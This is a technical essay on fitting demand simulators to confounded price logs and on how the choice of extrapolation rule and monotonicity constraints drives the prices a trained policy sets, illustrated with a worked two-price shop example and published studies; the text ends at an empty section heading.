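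Two reviewers questioned the result in The Unjournal's 2026 public evaluations, *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*. Lars Roemheld finds the experimental elasticity of −0.34 implausible. It implies that raising prices by 20% would reduce unit sales by 7% and increase revenue by about 12%, which could raise a grocer's net margin from 2–3% to 13–15%, and it is hard to see why a chain would forgo that much profit. Roemheld suspects that staff may not have posted all the assigned prices, that shoppers may not have noticed changes without a promotion label (93% of the ordinary price changes were temporary discounts), or that stockouts hid part of the response to price cuts. The second, anonymous reviewer notes that the experiment also changed the range of prices and that elasticity may differ across price levels, but doubts that this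 explains the whole gap.

If Roemheld is right, ordinary logs are less misleading than the study suggests. The anonymous reviewer's explanation is less reassuring for a firm, because a pricing policy will exploit estimates that are accurate at the old prices but wrong at new ones.

### Two demand models that fit the same log

When prices are endogenous, a firm can know the exact distribution of its logged data and still not know which of the logged prices is best. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) shows this with a hypothetical example of a hooded sweatshirt sold at the MIT campus shop. The shop pays $19 for each sweatshirt and has charged $20 on half of all days and $28 on the other half. It sold an average of 10/9 sweatshirts per day at $20 and 1/9 per day at $28, and it has enough data that noise in these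 averages is negligible.

Two consultants, Alice and Bob, each build a model of what customers would have bought each day at each of the two prices. Alice uses the average sales logged at each price as her estimate of expected daily sales at that price. Her model gives an expected daily profit of $1 × 10/9 ≈ $1.11 at $20 and $9 × 1/9 = $1.00 at $28, so she recommends $20. Bob's model gives $1.07 at $20 and $1.36 at $28, so he recommends $28. Both models exactly reproduce how often each combination of price and sales appears in the log.

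Alice's and Bob's models differ only about sales that nobody could have observed. For the days when the shop charged $20, Alice's model puts the chance that it would have sold a sweatshirt at $28 at 11%, the same as on the days when the price really was $28. Bob's model puts it at 19%. Nobody can tell from the log which figure is right, because each day had only one price. The models agree on the shape of the demand curve, since both match the same straight line through the data.

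An assumption about how the shop chose its prices would decide between them. Ignorability is the assumption that, among days with the same recorded features, the shop's choice of price was unrelated to what customers would have bought at each price. If the shop in effect chose its prices at random, ignorability holds even with no recorded features, and Alice is right. But suppose the shop also recorded home games, which fall on two days in 30, and charged $20 on five out of six of them. Suppose the log then shows these average sales:

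| Kind of day | Share of days | Sold at $20 | Sold at $28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No game | 28/30 | 1 | 1/11 |
| Home game | 2/30 | 2 | 1 |

If ignorability holds once games are taken into account, the expected sales at a price are the average over each kind of day, weighted by how common that kind of day is:

E[sales at price a] = Σₛ P(s) × E[sales | price a, day of kind s].

At $28 this gives 28/30 × 1/11 + 2/30 × 1 = 5/33, or about 0.15, which is Bob's figure. Alice's 1/9 is too low because only about 2% of the days at $28 were game days, compared with nearly 7% of all days.

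The formula needs sales at both prices on both kinds of day. If the shop had charged $20 on every game day, the bottom right cell would be empty even if ignorability held. Having data in every cell does not establish ignorability, because something unrecorded, such as the weather, might have affected both the price and demand. The firm has to argue for ignorability from knowledge of how people set the prices.

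The profit lost to confounding varies widely. In a simulation by Bertsimas and Kallus, the best price is 2.50 and earns 31.25, while a model fitted to endogenous prices leads to a price of 4.33, which earns no profit however much data is logged. They also prove that if true demand falls linearly with price, a model with small confounding errors earns at least a certain share of the best possible profit. That guarantee no longer holds once the error can reach about 17% of market size. In real data on online car loans, where the interest rate acts as the price, ignoring customers' recorded details led to detectably worse rates in some customer groups but not in others. A method that used those details recovered an estimated 36% to 70% of the lost profit, though that estimate itself assumes ignorability.

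### Reweighting a biased log

In *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022) try to train a better simulator on logs of this kind. They tested their method, GALILEO, at Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery firm that pays couriers an extra allowance per order at certain times of day. The policy must divide a fixed daily budget among the hours to maximize the number of orders that couriers pick up promptly. The allowance works like a price paid to couriers, so a larger one should increase the supply of deliveries.

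Meituan's experts had raised allowances when couriers were scarce and lowered them when couriers were plentiful, so high allowances coincided with low supply in the log. The ordinary way to fit a simulator is to minimise its average prediction error on the log. In nearly all of the six cities studied, simulators fitted this way predicted that paying couriers more would reduce deliveries, so the best policy in them was to cancel every allowance.

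A toy example from the same paper shows why minimizing the average error doesn't correct this. A controller pushes a ball towards a line at height 62.5. When the ball is at height y, the push is a = (62.5 − y)/15, and the next height is y + a on average. Apart from small random deviations in the pushes, y = 62.5 − 15a throughout the log, so the formula 62.5 − 14a predicts the next height almost as well as y + a. But an extra unit of push raises the ball by 1 in the true formula and lowers it by 14 in the other. Only the random deviations can separate the two formulas, and they barely affect the average error, so ordinary fitting learned a response in the wrong direction.

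GALILEO gives more weight to the records that expose such mistakes. In its ideal form, the simulator M solves

min over M, max over β, of E_log[ w_β(s, a) × error of M ],

where w_β(s, a) is how often a policy β would produce a combination of situation and action, divided by how often the old policy produced it. In other words, an imaginary opponent picks the policy for which the simulator predicts worst, and the simulator trains to do better on that policy. Finding the true worst case would require new data from the market, so GALILEO approximates it in a loop.

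1. A program learns to imitate the old policy.
2. The imitation runs inside the current simulator and produces artificial records.
3. Two classifiers learn to distinguish artificial records from real ones. One sees the situation, the action and the outcome, and the other sees only the situation and the action. The difference between their scores isolates errors in the predicted outcome.
4. The simulator trains to produce outcomes that pass as real, and gives extra weight to real records that it still reproduces badly.

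A rare hour with few couriers and a low allowance can therefore count for far more than its share of the log.

Chen and colleagues first tested GALILEO on nine artificial tasks resembling the ball example. When the old policy often deviated at random by large amounts, ordinary fitting did as well as GALILEO, with an error of 5.15 against 5.17. When deviations were at most 0.05 and occurred only 5% of the time, ordinary fitting had an error of 37.5 and GALILEO had an error of 6.2. A standard correction, which weights each record by the inverse of its action's estimated probability, had an error of 32.0.

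These tasks favour the method in one respect, because the true response to the action is a straight line, so a slope learned from tiny deviations remains correct far away from them. Where demand bends, as it does at 10 in the two-price shop, that slope may be wrong farther away. On three simulated robots, GALILEO also predicted better than ordinary fitting under policies other than the one in the log, but none of the models was good enough to train a reasonable policy over the usual 1,000 steps. Over 10 to 40 steps, policies trained on GALILEO's model scored 51 on average and those trained on ordinarily fitted models scored 21, where 100 is the score of a policy trained in the true environment.

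At Meituan, GALILEO's simulator predicted that supply rises with the allowance in all six cities. Data from a randomised trial in one city confirmed that the simulator could rank cases by how strongly they respond to an allowance, which the ordinary model failed to do. Chen and colleagues then used the simulator to plan allowances and tested the plan live. They randomly split each city into two parts, used the new plan in one and the experts' policy in the other, and compared how the two parts changed over 14 days. The share of orders that couriers accepted within five minutes rose by between 0.14 and 1.63 percentage points more under the new plan, with a median of 0.34. This is good evidence that the simulator was useful, but the tests did not measure what the reweighting added, because they compared the new plan with the experts' policy and not with a policy trained on an ordinary simulator.

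The derivation of GALILEO assumes that the old policy gave every action a positive probability in every situation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real logs may violate this, so they model the old policy as a normal distribution with a minimum spread, which makes the estimated probability positive everywhere. This allows the calculation to proceed but adds no observations. GALILEO can correct for rare combinations of situation and action by giving their records more weight, but it has no records to weight for a combination that never occurred. In the two-price example, the true demand curve and the straight line that predicts 42 sales at a price of 14 both have zero error at prices of 8 and 10, so reweighting the shop's records cannot make one fit better than the other.

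## Choosing how the demand curve continues beyond the observed prices

A demand simulator's extrapolation rule determines what its fitted curve predicts beyond the observed prices. An analyst can choose this rule deliberately, but the type of model often sets it without anyone noticing. In the two-price example, the shop ends up charging 14, 19 or 30 depending only on this rule.

### Four curves through the same two points

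Let D(p) be predicted sales at price p, so that predicted revenue is R(p) = p × D(p). Its slope is

R′(p) = D(p) + p × D′(p) = D(p) × (1 − e(p)), where e(p) = −p × D′(p) / D(p).

Here e(p) is the price elasticity without its minus sign. Revenue rises with price when e(p) is below 1 and falls when it is above 1. Training therefore pushes the price up until the simulated elasticity reaches 1 or the price hits its upper limit.

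*Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) lists linear, semi-log and log-log demand among the popular models for setting prices. Their demand curves are, respectively, a straight line, an exponential curve and a curve of constant elasticity. A fourth option keeps sales at their last observed level. All four can fit the shop's two observations exactly, 60 units at a price of 8 and 54 at 10.

For a straight line, D(p) = a − bp, the elasticity is bp/(a − bp). It reaches 1 at p = a/(2b), half the price at which the line hits zero. For the shop's line, 84 − 3p, this gives the price of 14 found earlier.

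For an exponential curve, D(p) = A × exp(−kp), the elasticity is kp, so revenue peaks at a price of 1/k. The shop's data give k = ln(60/54)/2 ≈ 0.053. The chosen price is therefore about 19, where the curve predicts 33.6 sales and revenue of 639.

With constant elasticity, D(p) = B × p^(−ε) and revenue is B × p^(1−ε). *A Note on Lerner Index, Cross-Elasticity and Revenue Optimization Invariants* (2014) gives this form for a standard retail sales model. The shop's data give ε = ln(60/54)/ln(10/8) ≈ 0.47. Since ε is below 1 at every price, revenue grows without limit as the price rises, and the policy sets the price at the cap of 30. If demand instead stays flat at 54, elasticity is zero, revenue is 54p, and the policy again sets the price at 30.

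| Extrapolation rule | Price chosen | Predicted sales | Predicted revenue | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 14 | 42 | 588 | 252 |
| Exponential | 19 | 33.6 | 639 | 0 |
| Constant elasticity | 30 | 32.1 | 964 | 0 |
| Flat | 30 | 54 | 1,620 | 0 |

All four curves fit the log perfectly, and requiring that demand never rise with price would rule out none of them. The three sloping curves also give similar elasticities at a price of 10, between 0.47 and 0.56, but differ in how quickly elasticity increases at higher prices. In the real market, elasticity jumps to 1.67 just above 10 because demand starts falling three times as fast. The shop could have earned 540 by staying at 10.

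A flat continuation gives cautious sales forecasts only below the observed prices, where it predicts that a price cut will attract no new customers. Above them, it is the riskiest rule in the table because it predicts that no customers will leave, however high the price goes.

Constant elasticity can also push prices to the other extreme. If the fitted elasticity has a magnitude ε above 1, revenue rises without limit as the price falls, so a policy that maximises revenue sets the lowest price allowed. The ordinary grocery logs in the study by Bray and colleagues would have this effect, since they imply an elasticity of −1.97. A policy that maximises profit would instead set the price at ε/(ε − 1) times the unit cost, which is about twice the unit cost for these logs.

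### How much the choice matters in practice

In *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit*, Khraishi and Okhrati (2022) studied about 200,000 applications to an American online car lender. They fitted a logistic curve to predict whether an applicant would accept a given interest rate, then picked the most profitable rate for each applicant in a test set. The new rates differed from the old ones by 24% on average. A logistic model predicted that they would raise profit by 34%. Other response models, which predicted acceptances about as well, gave estimates for the same rates from −7% to +34%, averaging 12.6%. The highest estimate came from the type of model that had chosen the rates, as one would expect from model exploitation. Nobody charged the new rates, so the true figure is unknown, and some of the differences between the estimates may come from rates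 inside the observed range.

Economists who predict the effects of mergers have the same difficulty. In *Pass-Through and the Prediction of Merger Price Effects*, Miller, Remer and colleagues (2016) generated 3,000 artificial sets of market conditions and fitted four standard demand systems to each, all with the same elasticities at current prices. The median predicted price rise after a merger was 8% with linear demand, 9% with logit demand, 18% with the "almost ideal" system (in which a product's share of spending depends on the logarithms of prices) and 30% with constant elasticities. A firm that knows exactly how customers respond to small price changes can therefore still badly mispredict their response to a large one.

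The choice matters less when the candidate curves have similar shapes. *An Empirical Analysis of Optimal Nonlinear Pricing in Business-to-Business Markets* (2023) compares logistic and normal distributions for the unexplained part of customers' valuations. The two fit almost equally well, with average errors of 0.2951 and 0.2946 on a likelihood measure, and lead to similar price schedules. Both are bell-shaped and differ mainly in their tails, so this is a much milder test than comparing a straight-line demand curve with a constant-elasticity one.

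Prices optimised on a wrong curve can still earn more than the old prices. Khraishi and Okhrati built artificial markets from the loan data, where they knew the true response. When that response had the same logistic form as the fitted curve, the optimised rates earned 99.8% of the best possible return. When a neural network generated the response, the optimised rates earned 83.1% and the old rates 76.9%. The fitted curve was wrong in its details in those markets, but the true response had no sharp bend just beyond the observed prices, unlike in the two-price example.

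### The rule that comes with each type of model

A regression tree splits records into groups with questions such as "is the price above 9?" and predicts the average of each group. The two-price shop's tree can split only between 8 and 10, so it predicts 54 sales at every price above the split. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026) show this flattening on artificial data in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* and point out that such trees cannot predict outcomes beyond the range they were fitted to.

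Combined trees have the same problem. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so its predictions also stay within the range of observed outcomes, as *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) adds that a forest's prediction beyond the data is close to the values of the nearest training samples. Gradient-boosted trees are summed rather than averaged (*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, 2019), but each tree is flat beyond its last split, so the sum is too. A firm that fits ordinary boosted trees to prices and sales has therefore chosen the flat rule, even if unintentionally. Some trees fit a straight line within each group instead of an average, but Andonovikj and colleagues warn that these can extrapolate aggressively, especially from groups with few records.

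Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that the predictions of such a network approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks trained with squared error in very small steps. In experiments with other sizes and settings, predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training data.

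The theorem concerns moving away from the origin by scaling up every input together, whereas a pricing policy changes the price and leaves the season or the customer's age alone. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so its prediction still eventually becomes a straight line when only the price rises. But the theorem does not establish at what price this happens or guarantee that the line slopes downward.

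Second, the demand curve that a straight line implies depends on how the network's input and output are scaled. If the network predicts the logarithm of sales, a straight line means exponential demand when the input is the price, and constant elasticity when the input is the logarithm of the price. Two analysts could use the same network and the same sales data, differ only in how they scaled the columns, and get prices of 19 and 30 for the two-price shop.

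Xu and colleagues found that even when true demand is linear, networks extrapolated it well only if the training data covered enough directions. Errors were much larger when one input had been constant throughout training. Networks with units other than ReLU extrapolate differently. Tanh units level off at both ends, so a network built from them eventually goes flat. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution against applying the ReLU result to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The error of the GELU network they measured grew on both sides, even though a single GELU unit approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other, which suggests that a network of them would flatten out on one side.

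A Gaussian process predicts sales at a new price from the sales at observed prices, with weights that depend on how far apart the prices are. Far from any observed price, the predictions of the usual versions return to the prior mean, the level of sales the analyst set before fitting. *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes* (Ambrogioni, 2023) gives an informal proof for all versions in which the correlation between sales at two prices depends only on the distance between the prices and fades fast enough as that distance grows. These include the two most common choices.

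For pricing, returning to the prior mean can be worse than a flat continuation. Analysts often set the prior mean to the average of the data, which for the two-price shop is 57 if it charged both prices equally often. If correlations fade over a few units of price, predicted sales rise from 54 at a price of 10 to 57 at 30, when they should fall. Simulated revenue at 30 is then 1,710, the highest figure yet. With a prior mean of zero, predicted sales eventually fall to zero, but how soon depends on how quickly the correlations fade.

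The same reversion can distort a curve within a gap in the data. *Gaussian Process with dissolution spline kernel* (2024) describes a model of how tablets dissolve over time. Without the measurements at two time points, the model's predictions moved towards the prior mean of zero, so they did not rise steadily as the true curve does.

Ambrogioni proposes versions that do not return to the prior mean. The simplest is based on a random walk and stays at the value of the nearest observation. That may suit data that drift over time, but here it gives the flat rule again. It is more useful for a firm to replace the constant prior mean with a demand curve it has reason to believe, since the process will return to that curve away from the data.

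In a logit demand model, each customer's probability of buying falls along an S-shaped curve as the price rises. Predicted sales approach zero at high prices, and *Price Setting on a Network* (2019) shows that revenue does too. Revenue therefore cannot keep rising with price, but its peak depends on the size of the market, meaning how many customers would buy at a very low price. Sales at two prices are not enough to determine that number. Each row below uses a logit curve that fits the shop's log perfectly.

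| Assumed market size | Price chosen | Predicted revenue | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 11.4 | 553 | 473 |
| 100 | 14.0 | 586 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 18.5 | 634 | 0 |

As the assumed market grows, the curve approaches the exponential one. The curve also depends on whether customers respond to the price itself or to its logarithm; *On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand* (2010) covers both kinds of model. If the market is 100 and customers respond to the logarithm, the shop's revenue peaks at a price of about 95 instead of 14. Training would again raise the price to the cap of 30, where the model predicts revenue of 780.

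### Evidence from outside the log

The log doesn't show demand beyond the observed prices, so the choice of a rule for continuing the curve has to be justified with other information. The most useful single fact is often the price at which demand ends. Cohen, Perakis and Pindyck argue in *A Simple Rule for Pricing with Limited Knowledge of Demand* that a firm can often estimate this price even when it knows little else about demand. They mean a price at which perhaps a few percent of the market would still buy, since one enthusiast might pay almost anything.

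A firm can estimate the price at which demand falls to zero by comparing its product with the alternatives, as when a drug company prices a new ulcer drug at a multiple of an older one. Demand for music downloads ends roughly at the price where buying the CD and copying the songs becomes cheaper. A firm can also survey customers, hold focus groups, auction early units, or initially sell fewer units than people want and watch resale prices. Auctions and resale prices give better evidence than surveys because the buyers spend their own money.

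The two-price shop can combine such an estimate with its log. Suppose it draws a straight line from 54 sales at a price of 10 to zero sales at m, the price where it believes demand ends. Revenue along that line would peak at m/2, so the shop stays at 10 for any m up to 20. The true value of m is 16, so the shop could overestimate it by a quarter without losing revenue. If it estimated m at 24, it would charge 12 and earn 432, which is 108 less than the best price earns but better than any result in the first table.

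Cohen and colleagues designed a pricing rule for new products with no sales history. It treats the whole demand curve as a straight line and sets the price halfway between the unit cost and m. With no unit cost and m = 16, the shop would charge 8 and earn 480. They tested the rule on 100,000 randomly generated demand curves. With no unit cost, knowing the true curve would have raised profit by less than 14% on average, and by less than 41% for nine curves in ten. The rule does worse if m is wrong. In one family of curves, when m was estimated 20% too low, the best price would have earned 50% more than the rule's price. Constant-elasticity demand has no end price, so they had to cut the curve off at m before applying the rule.

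Demand curves for similar products can also help predict sales beyond the observed prices. If a shop has sold other brands of coffee at 12 and 14, for example, those sales are evidence of how its own brand would sell there. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) estimates the prior mean and correlations from a collection of earlier curves, instead of requiring someone to choose them by hand, so predictions beyond the data follow patterns seen in those curves. This helps only if the other products sold at the prices in question and their customers behave similarly. If the firm priced its whole range cautiously, the earlier curves will lack data at the same prices as the log.

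Miller and colleagues choose between demand systems using cost pass-through, the share of a cost increase that sellers pass on to customers. Pass-through depends on how the slope of demand changes with price, which is where the extrapolation rules differ. In their artificial markets, the median firm passed on 53% of a rise in its own cost under linear demand and 187% under constant elasticities. They deliberately excluded the true demand system and picked the remaining one whose pass-through was closest to the observed figure. With exact pass-through data, the resulting forecasts were at least as good as those from an arbitrarily chosen wrong system in 90% of comparisons, and better in 57%.

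The method assumes that sellers already set the most profitable prices. A firm that is still learning its demand curve cannot assume this about itself, because its past pass-through may reflect only a habit such as adding a fixed margin. Pass-through by well-informed rivals would be more useful, but it would still describe demand only near current prices and could miss a bend in the curve further out.

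### Why cross-validation cannot choose the rule

Cross-validation splits the log into parts, fits a model to all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each part. It is a good way to detect a model that has fitted noise. But it gives all four curves the same score, as does any test on held-back sales at 8 and 10.

Testing more prices inside the observed range does little to show how demand continues beyond it. If the shop had also charged 9, the straight line would predict 57.0 sales at that price, the exponential curve 56.9 and the constant-elasticity curve 56.8. At 30, they predict 0, 19 and 32. If daily sales at 9 varied as random arrivals do, with a standard deviation of about 7.5, the shop would need nearly 4,000 days at that price to tell the first curve from the third with reasonable confidence, and it would still have learned only the shape between 8 and 10.

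Some firms cross-validate the revenue of a pricing method instead of its sales forecasts. In *Estimating profitable price bounds for prescriptive price optimization*, for example, Inokuma, Ikeda and Takano (2025) fit a linear demand model to the training data and find the best prices under it. They then fit a second linear model to the held-out data and use it to calculate what those prices would earn. This corrects for the optimism that comes from choosing among noisy estimates. It does not test whether demand is linear, because both models assume that it is. In the two-price shop, both parts of the data give the line 84 − 3p, so the best price under the first model is 14, and the second model also predicts revenue of 588 at that price. Inokuma and colleagues tested their methods on artificial data with linear demand, so their tests could not reveal this weakness.

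### Holding out the highest observed prices

A firm can partly test how the simulator extrapolates by holding out every record at the highest observed prices, rather than random records. The simulator then has to predict demand at prices above those it was trained on, and the firm can compare the predictions with the demand it recorded.

1. For each kind of situation, set aside all records at the highest few prices.
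2. Fit the simulator to the remaining records, once for each candidate rule.
3. Compare predicted and actual sales at the prices set aside, and note which rules predicted too much, since training will exploit overestimates.
4. Let each fitted simulator choose a price from the whole observed range, and look up what that price really earned.
5. Refit the rules that did well to the full log.

The two-price shop cannot run this test, because removing 10 leaves only one price, which is not enough to estimate a slope. Suppose it had also charged 6 and sold 66 units. The straight line fitted to prices 6 and 8 predicts 54 sales at 10, which is exactly right. The exponential curve predicts 54.5, the constant-elasticity curve 55.7 and the flat rule 60. The test correctly shows that the flat rule is wrong, and using that rule would have cost the shop all of its revenue. But the straight line passes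 the test perfectly, and the shop then moves to 14 and loses 288 per period, because sales at prices up to 10 don't show that the demand curve bends above 10.

Peng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *R&F-Inventory*, give a commercial example from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Their models predict how many views an advertising campaign will get, given its length and the price threshold below which it can displace other advertisements. A higher threshold or a longer campaign should bring more views. They left campaigns that were both long and high-priced out of the training data, then tested the models on them. Boosted trees were wrong by about 442,000 views on average, while five neural models designed to keep the predicted response rising were wrong by between 10,000 and 16,000. The gap was much smaller for the number of different people reached, where the error was 779 for the boosted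 trees and 260 to 444 for the neural models.

This result shows how badly a standard model can fail at the edge of its data, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extrapolation rule. The five other models differed from boosted trees in more than one way, and the training data included both high thresholds and long campaigns, but never together. The outcomes also came from replaying real advertising records offline, not from running the campaigns.

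Passing a test on held-out prices is weak evidence that the demand model is accurate at much higher prices. If a shop holds out its top price of 10 and trains on prices up to 8, it tests the model on a 25% increase, but its policy may triple the price from 10 to 30. The shop can make the test harder by holding out more of the range, but it then has fewer prices to fit the model to.

The days with the highest prices are also seldom a random sample of all days. In the earlier example, the manager charges 10 mainly on busy days, and average sales in the log were 48 at a price of 8 and 66 at a price of 10. If the records at 10 were held out for testing, the flat rule would predict sales of 48 at that price, and any falling curve would predict less. The flat rule would therefore be closer to the recorded average of 66, even though true demand falls as the price rises.

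## Imposing monotonicity on the demand curve

Raising a price rarely attracts customers, so a demand simulator that predicts more sales at higher prices is usually wrong. A policy trained on it will set the highest price it can. A monotonicity constraint rules out such predictions by requiring that predicted demand never rise with price, all else being equal. But it still allows a flat demand curve, under which revenue grows in proportion to price.

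*Monodense Deep Neural Model for Determining Item Price Elasticity* (Garg, Yaswanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that price and sales at Walmart often fail to move in opposite directions, so models without a monotonicity constraint frequently infer that raising the price increases sales. The paper attributes this mainly to seasons and to customers' preferences for certain products.

### A smaller error and the same price

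Suppose half of the two-price shop's weeks are busy and half are slack. Busy weeks follow the demand curve of the original example, and in slack weeks the shop sells 10 fewer units at each price, with a minimum of zero. The manager charged 10 in every busy week and 8 in every slack week, so the log shows sales of 50 units at a price of 8 and 54 at a price of 10. Price is endogenous, as in the earlier example of the busy days, and the shop cannot correct for this because nobody recorded which weeks were busy.

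The unconstrained straight line through the two points gives demand of 34 + 2p, which predicts 94 units and revenue of 2,820 at the price cap of 30. The closest curve that never rises predicts 52 units at both prices. Extending it flat to 30 gives predicted revenue of 1,560.

True sales at a price of 30 are zero, so all the revenue predicted at that price is error, and the constraint cuts it by 45%. But the policy still charges 30, so the shop earns nothing with or without the constraint. At a price of 10, it could have earned 490, averaged over both kinds of week.

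### Isotonic regression

The simplest monotone fit uses no formula for demand at all. Let the logged prices be p₁ < p₂ < … < pₘ, let zⱼ be average sales at price pⱼ, and let wⱼ be the number of weeks at that price. Isotonic regression chooses fitted sales f₁, …, fₘ to

minimise Σⱼ wⱼ (zⱼ − fⱼ)², subject to f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … ≥ fₘ.

Henzi, Mösching and Dümbgen (2020), in *Accelerating the Pool-Adjacent-Violators Algorithm for Isotonic Distributional Regression*, give the standard method, which finds the exact solution.

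1. Start with a block that contains only the lowest price. Its mean M is the average sales at that price, and its weight W is the number of weeks.
2. Add the next price as a new block.
3. If the new block's mean is at least as high as the mean of the block before it, merge the two. The merged block has weight W₁ + W₂ and mean (W₁M₁ + W₂M₂)/(W₁ + W₂).
4. Compare the merged block with the one before it, and keep merging until the last block has the lower mean or only one block is left.
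5. Go back to step 2 until no prices remain. The fitted sales at each price are the mean of its block.

Suppose a shop charged 6, 7, 8 and 9 for the same number of weeks each and sold an average of 70, 58, 52 and 67 units a week. The first three averages fall as the price rises, so they stay separate at first. The fourth is higher than the third, so the two are merged, giving 59.5. That is higher than the 58 units sold at a price of 7, so all three are merged, giving 59. The fitted sales are 70, 59, 59 and 59. The one high figure at the top price has flattened the curve from 7 to 9, the end of the range where a policy searches for higher revenue.

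*Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017) points out that the algorithm uses only the order of the prices, not their values. The fit would be the same if the top price had been 25 instead of 9. The algorithm also predicts nothing between or beyond the logged prices, so the analyst still has to choose how to interpolate and extrapolate.

The constraint is most useful when an upturn is only noise. *Nonparametric instrumental variable estimation under monotonicity* (2015) examines household demand for gasoline, where unconstrained estimates rise over some price ranges. The study attributes these rises to imprecise estimation, and the constrained curves lie within the unconstrained estimate's margin of error. The constrained curves are also significantly flatter at all three income levels, so households appear less sensitive to price. A seller using them would avoid the false upturns but would expect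 to lose fewer customers from a price increase.

### Trees, lattices and neural networks

In a simulator with many inputs, the constraint must hold whatever values the other inputs take. According to *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), the three main libraries for gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) enforce it by restricting how a tree may split the data. The libraries support this only for numeric inputs, so a firm that records prices as "regular" and "sale" cannot use it.

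Checking each split on price is not enough, because a later split on another input can break the order. Suppose a tree first separates low prices, with average sales of 60, from high ones, with average sales of 50. It then separates slack weeks from busy ones:

| | Slack weeks | Busy weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Low prices | 52 | 68 |
| High prices | 42 | 58 |

These figures are monotone, since sales fall with price in both kinds of week. But *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) explains that LightGBM at that time set a limit at the midpoint of the first two averages, which is 55 here. Later groups at low prices could not fall below this limit, and those at high prices could not rise above it, so the tree would predict 55 instead of both 52 and 58.

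Their faster alternative limits the predictions on each side of a split by the actual predictions on the other side, and updates these limits after every split. It allows a prediction of 52 for slack weeks at low prices, but then limits all high-price groups to 52 or less. A slower version keeps separate limits for separate parts of the data and reproduces the whole table. On census income data, their best method reduced the prediction loss by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at its best point, so the choice of method may matter little for forecasts. In all three versions, predictions stay flat beyond the observed prices.

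A lattice model is a look-up table with interpolation. The analyst lays a grid over the inputs, such as price and season, and training sets the predicted sales at each grid point. Predictions elsewhere are weighted averages of the values at the surrounding points. To make the model monotone, training requires that predicted sales at each point be no higher than at the next lower price in the same season. If the original two-price shop used grid points at 8, 10 and 30, any value from 0 to 54 at the last point would satisfy the constraint and fit the log perfectly. The starting value or a smoothing penalty would then determine the predicted sales at 30 used to train the policy.

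*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) divides monotone networks into two groups. Some are monotone by construction, including early designs that stack lattices in layers. Others are trained with a penalty wherever the prediction slopes the wrong way. Training usually applies this penalty only at points in the dataset, so it does not guarantee monotonicity elsewhere. For the shop, training would penalize a wrong slope at prices of 8 and 10 but not at 20.

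The usual way to build monotonicity into the network is to feed it the negative of the price, force all weights to be non-negative and use units whose output never falls as their input rises. With ReLU units, such a network can represent only convex functions. Its demand curve can become flatter as the price rises but never steeper, so it could not reproduce the bend at 10 in the shop's true demand, even with data around that price. Tanh units avoid this restriction, but the curve again goes flat at high prices. Sartor and colleagues prove that three hidden layers can fit any monotone set of points if the units level off on alternate sides from one layer to the next. The curve can then keep falling beyond the data, but the constraint does not determine how fast.

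Constraining only part of a model may not make its predicted demand monotonic in price. *Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials* (2026) describes a network in which one coefficient of a product's own price can never be positive, but predicted demand can still rise with price because other terms also contain the price. The same can happen when another input is calculated from the price, such as the percentage change in price since last month, which Garg and colleagues include. An analyst can check for this by plotting predicted sales over every allowed price, recalculating these inputs at each price.

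Garg and colleagues used more than a billion rows of sales data to compare a network constrained to be monotone in price with monotone boosted trees and a regression method without the constraint. On three later months, their weighted forecast errors were 30.9%, 35.9% and 36.1%, respectively. On a set of items with known elasticities, their estimates were off by an average of 0.36, 0.42 and 0.43. The network beat the monotone trees by far more than the trees beat the unconstrained method, so its lead probably owes more to its design than to monotonicity. The study did not test any pricing policies.

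### The advertising benchmark

In their test on Kuaishou's long, high-priced advertising campaigns, Peng and colleagues also measured how often each model broke monotonicity. They took pairs of campaigns in which the first had a schedule at least as long and a threshold at least as high as the second, and counted how often the model predicted a worse result for the first.

| Model | Average error, views | Wrong order, views | Average error, people reached | Wrong order, people reached |
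|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 442,453 | 61% | 779 | 56% |
| Hints | 16,227 | 31% | 444 | 11% |
| POSNN | 15,314 | 0% | 430 | 0% |
| MN | 11,979 | 0% | 260 | 0% |
| SMM | 11,841 | 0% | 344 | 0% |
| PWL | 10,298 | 0% | 301 | 0% |

The table offers little evidence that strict monotonicity explains the constrained models' lead. The hints model put 31% of pairs in the wrong order for views, yet its error was only 6% higher than that of POSNN, which put none in the wrong order. PWL, the most accurate model for views, uses a method that Sartor and colleagues class as a penalty, with no guarantee of monotonicity. Peng and colleagues tested neither boosted trees with the constraint nor a neural network without it, so much of the lead may come from differences in how trees and networks extrapolate.

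The constraint also suits these data because the offline replay that produced them counts how many existing advertisements a campaign could displace at each of 53 price thresholds, so the true response rises with the threshold by design. Nobody chose the thresholds in response to demand, whereas the shop's manager chose prices that way.

No policy was trained on these models, so even a fair comparison of their forecasts would not test for model exploitation. Like any average test error, these figures provide little information about the option a policy would choose. In the shop with busy and slack weeks, the constraint reduces the error at a price of 30 from 94 units to 52 but leaves the regret at 490. To measure exploitation, the researchers would have had to use each model to choose a campaign and then compare the campaign's predicted result with the true one.

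### Restrictions that bound revenue

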